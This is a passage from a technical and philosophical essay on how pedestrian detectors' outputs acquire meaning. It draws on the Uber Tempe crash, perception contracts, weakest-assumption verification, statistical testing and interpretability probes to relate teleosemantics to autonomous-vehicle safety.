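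The NTSB gives two explanations of why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. In another, it says the system could identify pedestrians anywhere but could not predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, and it attributes the wrong classifications to the difficulty of identifying objects. If the first explanation is right, the classifier worked as designed, and the design was bad. If the second is right, the classifier made an ordinary perceptual error, and the design made the consequences worse.

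Whether she counts as a missed pedestrian depends on how one scores the system. A score that ignored classes might include no miss, since the system detected an object and tracked it throughout. A score for pedestrians alone would include a miss for the whole 5.6 seconds. Neither would count the false predictions that she would stay still or move along the left lane, which kept the planner from treating her as someone about to enter the car's path. An analysis in terms of misrepresentation would count them, because it covers what the planner relied on as well as which objects the detector found.

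There is little sign of a malfunction in the narrow sense. The system reported no sensor or system failures, and Uber's other Volvos of that model used the same software. By the standard of Floridi and colleagues, the fault was in the design, and better designs were possible. In a simulation, Uber's software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo's own emergency braking system, which Uber's software had switched off, avoided her in 17 of 20 simulated variations of the crash, though Volvo assumed perfect sensors.

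At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system correctly placed her in the car's path and recognised an emergency, but it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the human operator to take over, but the operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. After that second, the system still did not brake hard because it was designed not to if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The report on which braking depended was right about where she was, so the failure to brake was neither a misdetection nor a misrepresentation. After the collision, Uber gradually removed the delay and told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased.

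## Deriving a checkable requirement from how the output is used

In the Tempe collision, the harm a wrong classification could do depended on how the planner used it. On a consumer theory, the way a system uses an output also determines what the output means. A verifier can therefore try to work out in which situations the controller's response to each output keeps people safe, and require the detector to produce that output only in those situations. Engineers already have methods for deriving such requirements, and one notion they use closely resembles Papineau's definition of content.

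### How late a report can be

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a person standing in its path. After the detector reports the person, *t* seconds pass before the brakes act, and the car then slows at a constant rate *a*. It covers *vt* during the delay and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so its stopping distance is

*D*(*v*) = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 5 + 10 = 15 metres at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Feifel and colleagues made more cautious assumptions, which give longer distances.

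If the first report comes when the gap is *g*, the car stops *g* − *D*(*v*) short of the person. The detector must therefore report a person in the path before the gap falls to *D*(*v*). This requirement is a simple perception contract, a relation between the true state of the world and a module's output that is enough for the controller to meet its safety requirement.

| Gap, with no report so far | At 10 m/s | At 15 m/s |
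|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Contract intact | Contract intact |
| 20 m | Contract intact | Contract broken |
| 12 m | Contract broken | Contract broken |

A miss at 40 metres does not break the contract at either speed, although a benchmark would count it as an error. At 15 m/s, the car takes two-thirds of a second to go from 40 metres to 30. If the camera takes ten images a second, the detector has about six more chances to find the person. At 10 m/s, it has about 25 more chances.

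The contract depends on the controller as well as the distance. One report is enough if the controller keeps braking after it. If the controller releases the brakes whenever an image produces no report, the detector has to keep reporting the person until the car stops. The proof also has to assume that nobody steps out too close for the car to stop, because no detector can help someone who steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s.

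### Success conditions and weakest assumptions

For Papineau, a representation stands for the condition that ensures the behaviour it prompts achieves its end. Verification has a similar notion, the weakest assumption. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, computed one for an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a controller steers accordingly. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

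The researchers left the camera and the network out of the analysis and let the estimates take any value. Let *M* be the controller and the plane, and *P* the safety requirement. An assumption *A* is the weakest one if, for every possible perception component *N*,

*M* combined with *N* meets *P* if and only if *N* satisfies *A*.

To find the assumption that the estimates must satisfy, a program starts from the states in which the plane has left the taxiway or turned too far. It then works backwards to the estimates that could lead there and forbids only those. For a coarse model with three positions and three headings, the controller and plane together had 99 states, while an assumption about the estimates alone needed seven.

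The parallel with Papineau is easiest to see for one output at a time. For an output *r*, let Safe(*r*) be the set of situations in which the controller's response to *r* keeps the system safe. The weakest assumption roughly requires the module to produce *r* only in situations in Safe(*r*), although the full assumption covers whole sequences of outputs. The controller corresponds to Papineau's consumer, the steering command to the behaviour, and the safety requirement to the end. In both cases, an output is right or wrong because of what it leads to, regardless of what usually causes it. The comparison is an interpretation, since Papineau does not discuss verification and Păsăreanu and colleagues do not discuss meaning.

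The parallel works better for silence than for reports. If the detector reports nothing, the car drives on, which is safe only if nobody is in its path within the stopping distance. That is close to what we would expect silence to mean. But if the detector reports a pedestrian, the car brakes, and a car that brakes on an empty road doesn't hit anyone. Safe(report) therefore includes every situation, and a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image satisfies the contract even though the car never moves. Papineau avoids this result because he asks when a behaviour brings a benefit, and a monkey gains nothing by looking up at a cloud.

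An engineer can fix this by adding a requirement against needless braking, for example that the car must not brake unless someone is in its path within 60 metres. A report is then acceptable only when someone is that close. But at 15 m/s, both a report and silence are acceptable when a person is 40 metres away. "A pedestrian is there" and "no pedestrian is there" can't both be true, so the contract has not given the outputs those ordinary contents. It also sets no requirements for reports about people on the pavement, who are pedestrians too.

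Conditions derived from use can also be too coarse. Suppose the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and pointing well to the right. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the network can wrongly place the plane near the line, or wrongly report that it is pointing straight, and still meet the requirement, as long as it does not make both errors. The correct estimate and the two permitted errors all make the controller turn left, so the requirement does not distinguish between them. If content came only from this requirement, all three estimates would mean the same thing.

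An output's content could become more specific if the output had more uses. In discussing the kimu, Papineau accepts that a signal used only to avoid predators may mean "predator-free", but argues that a visual system that guided many behaviours would represent whatever ensured the success of all of them. This reasoning supports reading boxes that serve the brakes, a planner and a driver's display as meaning "a person is at this place". The output may therefore get the ordinary meaning of "pedestrian" from its variety of uses, whereas a safety proof usually considers only one.

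The two notions also differ in the role of history. Papineau's ends come from selection, while an engineer computes a weakest assumption from the present controller and a written requirement. A network that formed by chance could satisfy that assumption, and someone who rejects teleosemantics can still use a perception contract. The weakest assumption is in this respect closer to success semantics, which Papineau traces to Frank Ramsey's work of 1927. On that theory, a belief is true in the circumstances in which acting on it would satisfy the believer's desires, without any appeal to biological functions.

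### Building a contract from images

Working out the braking contract took a few lines of algebra. When a network estimates several quantities and the vehicle's motion is more complicated, people can hardly write the contract by hand. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, have a program find it in four steps:

1. Engineers prove that the controller would be safe if it always received the true state. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every later step preserves.
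2. They collect images for which they know the true state, run the network on them, and pair each true state with the network's estimate. A solver checks whether acting on each estimate would preserve the invariant.
3. A learning program proposes a formula, in the form of a decision tree, that allows the harmless pairs and excludes the harmful ones.
4. The solver searches for a pair that the formula allows but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds this counterexample to its data and proposes a new formula. If it finds none, the formula is the contract.

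A contract must work in every situation with a given true state, including situations that differ in ways the network does not report. Astorga and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe if the camera and network always satisfy the contract and the model of the vehicle and its surroundings covers everything that can happen. The largest set of harmless pairs would be close to a weakest assumption. That set may be too complicated to express in any formula a solver can handle, so the program looks for a simpler formula that covers part of it.

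The researchers tested the method on a simulated electric car that follows a lane four metres wide. A network, LaneNet, estimates the car's distance from the centre line and its heading. The first invariant required that a combined measure of the car's deviations in position and heading never grow. This was too strict, because near the centre line even a tiny error can make LaneNet place the car on the wrong side, so that it steers slightly away from the line. The researchers then let the measure vary freely below a small limit. They had divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions, and the change raised the number of regions in which every training image was harmless from 22 to 30.

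The program found contracts for all 40 regions from 24,144 pairs when the formulas could use all four quantities and the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s. In the ten regions that contained harmful images, the contracts covered only the harmless images. The car was not safe with its actual network, LaneNet. LaneNet often failed when the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, and the controller drove the car off the road.

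The researchers then tested the contracts on 800 new simulated drives. With the looser invariant and all four quantities, the contracts agreed with a direct check of the invariant on 99.89% of pairs in the safe regions and 88.57% in the others. Since a contract should allow only harmless pairs, the disagreements should be cases where a contract excluded a harmless estimate. The guarantee has a small gap, because the solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples due to rounding and approximation, and the researchers accepted the contract in those cases without a complete proof.

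One of the contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and already pointing back towards it. Let *E* be the error in the estimated distance, in metres, and *H* the error in the estimated heading, in radians. In this notation, the contract is:

- if *E* + *H* < 0.163, then *H* must be less than 0.132 (about 7.6 degrees);
- otherwise, *E* + *H* must be less than 0.415 and a further condition on the estimated heading must hold.

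A perfect estimate has no error and satisfies the first line. An estimate with a large negative heading error also satisfies it, presumably because the error makes the car steer harder towards the centre, which does no harm in the twentieth of a second before the next estimate. The formula describes which errors the controller can tolerate, not what "the car is a metre left of the line" means.

### Whether content should vary with speed

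If a detector does not report a person 20 metres ahead, the car can safely continue at 10 m/s but not at 15 m/s. If an output's content were simply the condition for success, the same non-detection, produced by the same network from the same image, would be true at 10 m/s and false at 15 m/s.

A consumer theorist could accept this, since speed affects whether driving on will succeed. But a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going, so Millikan's reply about the lorry behind the car applies here too. It would also be odd if an engineer had to check the speedometer to find out whether a detector had made a mistake.

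Astorga and colleagues describe a case in which LaneNet detected only two lanes of a three-lane road, so its estimate placed the car in the left lane when it was in the rightmost one. The controller held its course instead of steering right, which preserved the invariant at low speed but broke it at higher speeds. A monitor that checked only the car's present safety would have accepted the estimate while the car was going slowly. The contract has to cover every speed at which the car might be travelling, so it rejects the estimate at any speed.

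By the same rule, a pedestrian detector for a car that can reach 15 m/s must always report people before the gap falls to 30 metres, even when the car is travelling at 10 m/s. Engineers who find this too strict can include speed in the contract and require a report before the gap falls to *D*(*v*). In either case, a report can still mean "a person is at this place" while the deadline changes. It seems better to vary the requirement than the content. If an empty list means that no pedestrian is in view, a list that omits a visible person 40 metres away is false but does not break the contract. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) makes the same distinction in practical terms, observing that vision failures do not all matter equally for safety.

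### Replacing the camera and network with error rates

A contract sets a limit on errors but doesn't show how often a network will exceed it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues estimated this for the taxiing system, which Boeing is developing. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it produced each output for each true state. The plane was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 images. The output was "straight" for 4,748 of these, "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

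The researchers then replaced the camera and network with a random choice that had these probabilities. A probabilistic model checker combined this with the controller and the plane's motion to calculate the chance that the plane would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. The researchers also tried a guard that checked the network's activations for patterns associated with large errors. If the guard found one, the system took another image, and the system stopped after repeated failures. About 82% of the images passed. Accuracy on these was 66% for position and 76% for heading, compared with 62% and 70% on all the images. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway also fell.

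The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. It also assumes that the errors at each step are independent, which matters a great deal for pedestrians. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of images, and the car is safe if at least one of the next four images produces a report. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If low sun causes the misses and affects all four images alike, the chance is 1 in 10. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a limit of 2 in 10,000 for failing to detect a certain sign during one taxi operation. A chance of 1 in 10,000 would meet such a limit, but a chance of 1 in 10 would be 500 times the limit.

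Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring errors separately for different conditions. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing a vehicle's sensors and software together, gives ranges for the miss and false-alarm rates for each class of object, appearance and environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes ranges of probabilities in the model and validates the model in the environment where the system will operate.

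A weakest assumption can instead serve as a monitor while the plane is moving, as Păsăreanu and colleagues showed in their other study. The system has no access to the plane's true position, so the monitor can check only the estimates and must reject any sequence of them that might be dangerous. This guarantees safety in the model, provided the system stops in time after a rejection. But the calculated probability of at least one rejection approached 1 as the run became longer, even for the more accurate of two networks.

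### From the street to the pixels

A proof that a detector satisfies its contract would have to cover every state *s* of the street and every set of conditions *e*, such as light and weather. Let *f* be the network and *R* the process by which a scene becomes an image. For every *s* and *e*, the proof would have to show that

the pair (*s*, *f*(*R*(*s*, *e*))) satisfies the contract.

Engineers know *f* exactly because they have all the weights, but nobody has an exact description of *R*. The code relates outputs to pixels, while the contract relates them to people in the road. Astorga and colleagues conclude that no one can formally prove that a perception module satisfies its contract, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true states. Hsieh, Li and colleagues also expected full verification of perception to remain difficult when they presented an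 earlier version of the approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

A verifier can prove some properties of *f* alone. The most common is local robustness, which means that the output stays the same when the pixels of a given image change slightly. But a detector may be locally robust on an image of a mannequin and still report the mannequin as a pedestrian.

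One response is to build a model of *R*. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a mapping from states to images and calculates bounds on the images that a range of states can produce. Existing tools can then determine which states the system could reach. The proof is sound, but only for the scenes that the mapping describes. If a mapping for street scenes included people in coats but none under umbrellas, a proof based on it would not apply to a street where someone had an umbrella up, and nothing in the proof would reveal the omission.

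Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, look for the conditions under which a contract holds. Their contract gives a set of possible outputs for each true state, and the set must include everything the perception module produces. They must also show that the system stays stable whichever output in the set it receives. To do this they use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its goal. They applied the method to a visual landing system, using images from rendered simulations and Google Earth, in environments described by a limited number of parameters. The result is a range of conditions in which the system should work. A car manufacturer could use such a range to decide when to switch a system off. The reliability of the range depends on how well the parameters and images represent real conditions.

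*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract at runtime. Its method finds the true states that the contract allows for the network's output, then applies a rule about risk to correct the estimate. A contract has to connect such states to Safe(*r*), because the system is safe only if every true state that could produce an output *r* belongs to Safe(*r*). The detector and camera determine which states could produce *r*, and the controller determines Safe(*r*). A verifier therefore has to study both the producer and the consumer, even if only one of them fixes what the output means.

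An older objection, which *VERIFAI* also raised, is that perception may be impossible to specify formally. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues argued this about networks that imitate human perception, but thought engineers could specify the whole system precisely. For emergency braking, they required that a moving vehicle stay more than a fixed minimum distance from surrounding objects. In earlier work they had used such requirements to derive constraints on a network's inputs, but these showed only where to look for failures, not what the network should do.

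Perception contracts answer part of this objection. The network's specification is derived from the requirement on the system, so nobody has to describe a pedestrian in pixels. But checking the output still requires a true state to compare it with. In the taxiway and lane examples, the true state is a distance and an angle, which instruments can measure. For a pedestrian detector, it includes whether something in the road is a person, and someone has to decide whether that covers a child on a scooter or a person sitting in the open boot of a car. Someone must also decide which objects the system's requirement says the vehicle has to avoid. Deriving the contract from use therefore lets designers debate the definition of "pedestrian" in ordinary language, as part of a written requirement, but they still have to supply that definition themselves.

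### Requirements based on what people can see

Human vision can serve as a standard without a definition of a pedestrian or a model of how scenes become images. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They alter real photographs with effects such as frost, blur or noise, and use a score from 0 to 1 to measure how much each alteration degrades the image to human eyes.

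Two requirements follow for each kind of alteration. Within the range that people tolerate, the network's accuracy on altered images must be at least as high as on the originals. Its answers must also stay the same as often as they do when the alteration is barely noticeable. The second requirement can be checked without labels.

To find the tolerated ranges, the researchers showed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. People's accuracy held until the score reached 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for random colour changes. They then tested ResNet-50 on images with added noise, and it narrowly failed both requirements. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, and at the researchers' 95% confidence level the fall could have been as large as about 1.5 points. The failure means only that the test could not rule out a fall in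 accuracy.

The tolerated ranges apply only to similar images. On a collection of much smaller images, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A more serious weakness is that both requirements are relative. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet-50 meets the accuracy requirement because it is right about one image in three both before and after a change in brightness. A detector that always reports mannequins as pedestrians, with or without frost, could meet the consistency requirement.

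These requirements can complement a braking contract, which sets the distance by which the detector must report a person but doesn't specify which weather a proof or test should include. The human standard supplies a minimum. If people can still recognise someone through frost, the detector must still report that person by the required distance. The braking contract also requires a report when glare hides a person from human eyes but the car's lidar detects them, even though the human standard doesn't.

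## Testing whether a module tracks what it was selected to track

A safety requirement about pedestrians applies to a detector's reports only if those reports are about pedestrians, and it protects people only if the reports are usually right. Engineers can look for evidence on both points in the detector's development records, its behaviour on test images and the network's activations.

### What an audit of the records can confirm

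On a historical theory, the claim that a detector has the function of indicating pedestrians is about the past, so an auditor can check it against the training images, the annotation guidelines, the loss, the rule for choosing among trained versions and the written purpose. The auditor can also compare these records with what people did. For instance, opening a random sample of label files would show whether annotators had boxed the figures on bus shelters, against the guidelines.

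*Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) contains a record of this kind. In the system it describes, one network finds people and another reports their attributes, such as age group. The paper names its datasets and label protocols, and documents a change to the loss that gave more weight to examples in which an attribute was present. With the change, mean accuracy on test images rose from 0.667 to 0.725. The second network found more of the attributes that were present but also reported more that were not, and a measure of how well it ranked the examples fell slightly, from 0.536 to 0.528. An auditor can conclude that the weighted loss favoured finding attributes over avoiding false reports of them. The attribute tests used pictures already cropped around a person, so they did not measure how the first network's misses affect the final reports.

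An audit also has to show that the records describe the network in the car. Engineers can use a checksum, a short number that is computed from a file and almost certainly changes if the file does. A matching checksum is good evidence that the car has a copy of the audited network. It can't show what the copy was installed to do, which was the difference between the mannequin counter and the pedestrian detector.

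Records can also show which properties the training images failed to separate. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, a study of how much object detectors depend on backgrounds, measure how strongly an object *o* goes with a setting *c* by

log[P(*o*, *c*) / (P(*o*)P(*c*))] / −log P(*o*, *c*)

Here P(*o*, *c*) is the share of images that contain both. The score is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they only ever occur together. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens. The researchers use the score to choose test backgrounds, but an auditor could apply it to a training set. If every pedestrian is on a zebra crossing and every crossing has a pedestrian on it, the score is 1, and the auditor cannot tell from the records whether training selected for pedestrians or crossings.

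An auditor should read a lower score alongside a count of the training images that separate pedestrians from crossing stripes. Suppose that, of 1,000 training images, 300 show a pedestrian on a crossing, 30 an empty crossing, 30 a pedestrian elsewhere and the rest neither. The score is still 0.84, although 60 images separate the two. But the count shows only that responding to stripes would have raised the loss, not that training removed the response.

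Even a perfect audit would not show that the detector works, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained had nearly identical records but differed noticeably on pixelated images.

### How much a test without misses proves

Suppose a detector finds all 3,000 labelled pedestrians in a test, and let *m* be its true miss rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *m* = 0.001 this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and for any higher miss rate it is smaller. The test therefore bounds the miss rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* trials without a miss give a bound of about 3/*n* at the same confidence, so showing that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

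The trials have to be independent, and successive video images of one person are not. If the 3,000 images show 30 people, 100 times each, and the detector either always finds a given person or never does, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%.

The bound also holds only for pedestrians drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. If slightly fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector could miss every wheelchair user and still have a miss rate below 0.1%. If all the test pedestrians were on crossings, the bound doesn't apply to pedestrians elsewhere. Misses also go uncounted when both the annotator and the detector overlook a person.

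Measuring error rates separately for different groups can reveal differences that don't show in an average. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that the miss rate was on average about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared pedestrians whose joints were visible with those whose joints were hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 4.7 points for the eyes, ears or nose. The detectors were also more likely to miss people whose legs were together, as they often are when someone is waiting to cross.

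These results show a weakness in the detector's performance, but they don't show that its reports mean "an adult with visible legs is here". Similarly, a smoke alarm that responds slowly to smouldering cushions isn't therefore an alarm for flames only. The results do suggest which properties to investigate, because a detector that depends on legs may also respond to things that merely look like legs.

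### Changing one property at a time

If two properties always occur together in the test images, an error rate cannot show which one the detector responds to. A paired test separates them by changing one and keeping the other fixed. For pedestrians and crossings, engineers would need four versions of each scene: one with both, one with only the pedestrian, one with only the crossing, and one with neither.

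| Scene | A detector that responds to people | A detector that responds to stripes | A detector that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a crossing | Report | Report | Report |
| Person, stripes removed | Report | No report | No report |
| Stripes, person removed | No report | Report | No report |
| Neither | No report | No report | No report |

A test set in which people and stripes always go together contains only the top and bottom rows, where all three detectors behave alike.

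Zlotnikov and colleagues ran a large test of the kind in the second row, with everyday objects instead of pedestrians. They took photographs from COCO, a standard collection, that each showed a single object from one of 30 classes, such as vehicles, animals and furniture, and replaced the background with another real scene. Misses per image rose for all five detectors, by 90% for Deformable DETR and by 227% for Faster R-CNN. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, but this is harder to interpret because the researchers had chosen new backgrounds without detectable objects.

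Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the lost objects, because the background affected whether the detectors proposed an object at all. On the backgrounds that least suited the object, the share of objects for which a detector produced a well-placed candidate box, whatever its score, fell by 22.5%. Where a candidate remained, its score fell by only about 3%.

The same study rotated objects within their original scenes, and misses among the rotated objects rose by an average of 93.5%. This suggests that an unusual orientation alone can prevent detection, as it might for the cyclist lying in the road.

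A detector tested on edited images may be responding to the editing. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) found such an effect in networks that search for pictures of a given object. When the researchers blanked out the background and a search failed, the network's summary of the image most resembled other pictures with plain backgrounds, because the summary included the blank area. Software that edits people can also change more than its user asked for. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of edited portraits, and more often when the original showed an Indian or Black person than a white person. If engineers used such software to remove a crossing from under a pedestrian, they might change the pedestrian too. One precaution is a sham edit, in which they cut the person out and paste them back into the same place. Any change in the detector's reports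 must then come from the editing.

Zlotnikov and colleagues checked for this problem by varying how they blended the objects into the backgrounds and by analysing unedited photographs. They ranked 36,335 objects in the unedited photographs by how well each suited its setting. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least suitable fifth than in the middle fifth. Objects in unusual settings may also be smaller or partly hidden, so this comparison is less controlled than the one using edited images, but editing can't explain the difference. The detectors also missed 8% to 23% more objects in the most typical settings than in the middle fifth. The researchers suggest that the detectors had learned narrow combinations of object and setting, including particular lighting and scale.

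They then retrained one detector with about 11,000 edited images added to its training data. Depending on the type of edit, it missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects in ordinary photographs. It also issued 22% to 36% more reports, so part of the improvement may reflect a greater tendency to report. But average precision, which takes false alarms into account, also rose slightly. Changing the detector's selection history changed what it responded to, as one would expect if separating two properties in training makes a network rely less on the wrong one.

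A paired test measures sensitivity very well, but it cannot show whether reports that vary with the stripes are about stripes, as Neander's theory holds, or are false reports of people.

### Finding information inside a network and testing its use

Researchers can also look for a state inside the network that represents pedestrians. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding developed the criteria for language models but intends them for neural networks more generally.

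To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives the activations and predicts the property. For a pedestrian detector, they would record the activations of one layer on thousands of images, train the probe on some of them to predict whether a pedestrian is present, and test it on the rest. The result sets a minimum on the information in the activations:

information ≥ uncertainty without the activations − the probe's average loss

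If half the images contain a pedestrian, the uncertainty about whether a given image contains one is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a pedestrian is present.

A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information the probe finds. It can also succeed without finding the intended property. For example, a probe for pedestrians may detect stripes instead if the two usually occur together. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar et al., 2022) proves that a probe is likely to rely partly on other features even when the relevant ones alone would allow perfect accuracy.

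Information alone also cannot explain error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who at first reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so the mistake must have something to do with how the rest of the system uses those states.

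Harding tests whether a detector uses information about pedestrians by altering its activations so that probes' predictions about pedestrians become less certain, while their predictions about other properties, such as cars and lighting, stay the same. If the detector then gets worse at reporting pedestrians, it was using the information. The damage has to be of the expected kind. Harding discusses a language model that must choose between "is" and "are" after "the man with the children". If removing information about singular and plural brings the probabilities of "is" and "are" closer together, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the intervention has probably disturbed something else. Since any large enough change to the activations might do damage, researchers can compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size.

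Testing for misrepresentation requires correcting the activations. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian at an empty crossing, and probes on a middle layer also indicate one. The researchers alter that layer until the probes indicate that nobody is there, again leaving other properties alone. If the false report disappears, the layer was misrepresenting the scene by Harding's definition. If the report remains, the error may have arisen elsewhere, perhaps because later layers respond directly to stripes. An engineer could use the result to decide which part of the network to investigate.

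However, "correcting" the activations requires a true label, and calling the new output better requires a standard for the task. Harding openly stipulates the task. If the task were to find crossings, the original report would have been right and the intervention would have made it wrong. The experiment can locate an error once someone has said what the detector is for, and the evidence for its purpose is in the records or in how the controller uses the reports. Harding also accepts that if two properties are correlated in training and no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

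Some philosophers would drop misrepresentation as a criterion for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation, and that tying representation to a single task makes the notion less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its purposes because its standards already cover whether a model's beliefs are accurate. Dropping the criterion is reasonable when deciding whether a model has representations, but a verifier tracing a false report still needs a way to tell a state that is wrong from one that means something else.

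### A simple algorithm with errors or a complicated one without

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider whole algorithms as well as single properties. Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results.

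A network implements this algorithm if researchers can translate the network's states into the algorithm's steps so that interventions have corresponding effects:

translation of (the network after a change) = the algorithm after the matching change

For example, changing the activations that correspond to "the faces match" should change the final answer just as changing that step of the algorithm would. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier found that a trained network implemented the algorithm in this sense. They found the correspondence only after rotating the space of activations, because the steps corresponded to weighted combinations of units rather than to groups of individual units.

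Suppose a network fits the algorithm except on one pair of faces. The faces differ, but the network enters the state it normally enters when faces match, and it gives the wrong answer. Under this algorithm, the state seems to misrepresent the faces as matching. A more complicated algorithm that treats the pair as a special case fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the state is not mistaken. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation inside a network seems to depend on preferring some descriptions to others that may be more accurate.

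They give two possible reasons for preferring the simple algorithm. The first is that the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it, as in Buckner's theory. The second is that simple algorithms may generally predict behaviour better. Neither reason helps much with a detector with fixed weights and systematic mistakes. Such a detector does not correct itself, and a description that includes its mistakes predicts its reports better, as with Demski's structural optimisation.

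The choice of translation also matters. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others (2025) that every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, given fairly weak assumptions and no limit on how complicated the translation may be. With a sufficiently flexible translation, researchers could therefore find a "pedestrian" step in any detector that solves the task, so finding one would show nothing distinctive about that detector. Many researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, partly because later layers can easily use information in that form.

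Geiger and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs. A child who has learned the simple algorithm with shapes and faces should also be able to apply it to shapes and arrows. Likewise, researchers who have found a "pedestrian" step using images of people on crossings should predict what the detector will do when someone steps out between parked cars, and then test that prediction. If the step stays inactive and the detector reports nothing, they have found at most a state that detects people on crossings.

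### When an error looks like a second meaning

John Wentworth and Steve Petersen argue in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that researchers who look only for correlations can mistake a network's internal error for a second meaning. For example, if an activation for horses sometimes occurs when the image shows a cow at night, more images of such cows only strengthen the conclusion that the activation means both "horse" and "cow at night". Wentworth and Petersen suggest finding out what training optimised the activation for, although Wentworth adds that this may not be the right solution.

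One commenter proposes instead judging the activation by the predictions it leads to, which also allows for a mixed meaning. If the network predicts that brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may be what the activation means. A detector that outputs only boxes and scores makes no such predictions, but engineers could apply the test to one that feeds a tracker. If the detector reports a mannequin as a person and the tracker predicts that it will walk across the road, the prediction fails. But the tracker's assumption about how people move may be at fault, since a real person who stood still would produce the same failed prediction. The test works best when a module makes several predictions that would all fail for the same reason.

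Another commenter doubts that past selection can make the response to a cow an error if no cow at night ever appeared during training. Training would then never have selected against the response, just as it would never have selected against reports at empty crossings if the data contained no empty crossings. The commenter suggests asking instead whether future selection would remove the response. For a detector, this depends on whether engineers would retrain it if they discovered the response, which again depends on their purpose.

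There are two other possible explanations for an activation that occurs for both horses and cows. The method used to find the activation may be inaccurate, and the network's real horse detector may never respond to cows. Or the network may have no horse detector. Training improves the network's overall performance, which can be excellent even if each part responds to an odd assortment of things, provided that later parts combine those responses well. Calling such a part's response to a cow a mistake presupposes that the part has a function of its own. Researchers can get some evidence about this by removing the response and measuring whether the network's final output gets better or worse.

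### Evidence against content and evidence against performance

If a manufacturer claims that a detector's reports mean "a pedestrian is at this place", the same finding can refute that claim on one theory and show only poor performance on another.

| Finding | If the designers' purpose fixes content | On Neander's theory |
|---|---|---|
| The specification asked for any obstacle of human size | Counts against the claim about content | Has no direct bearing |
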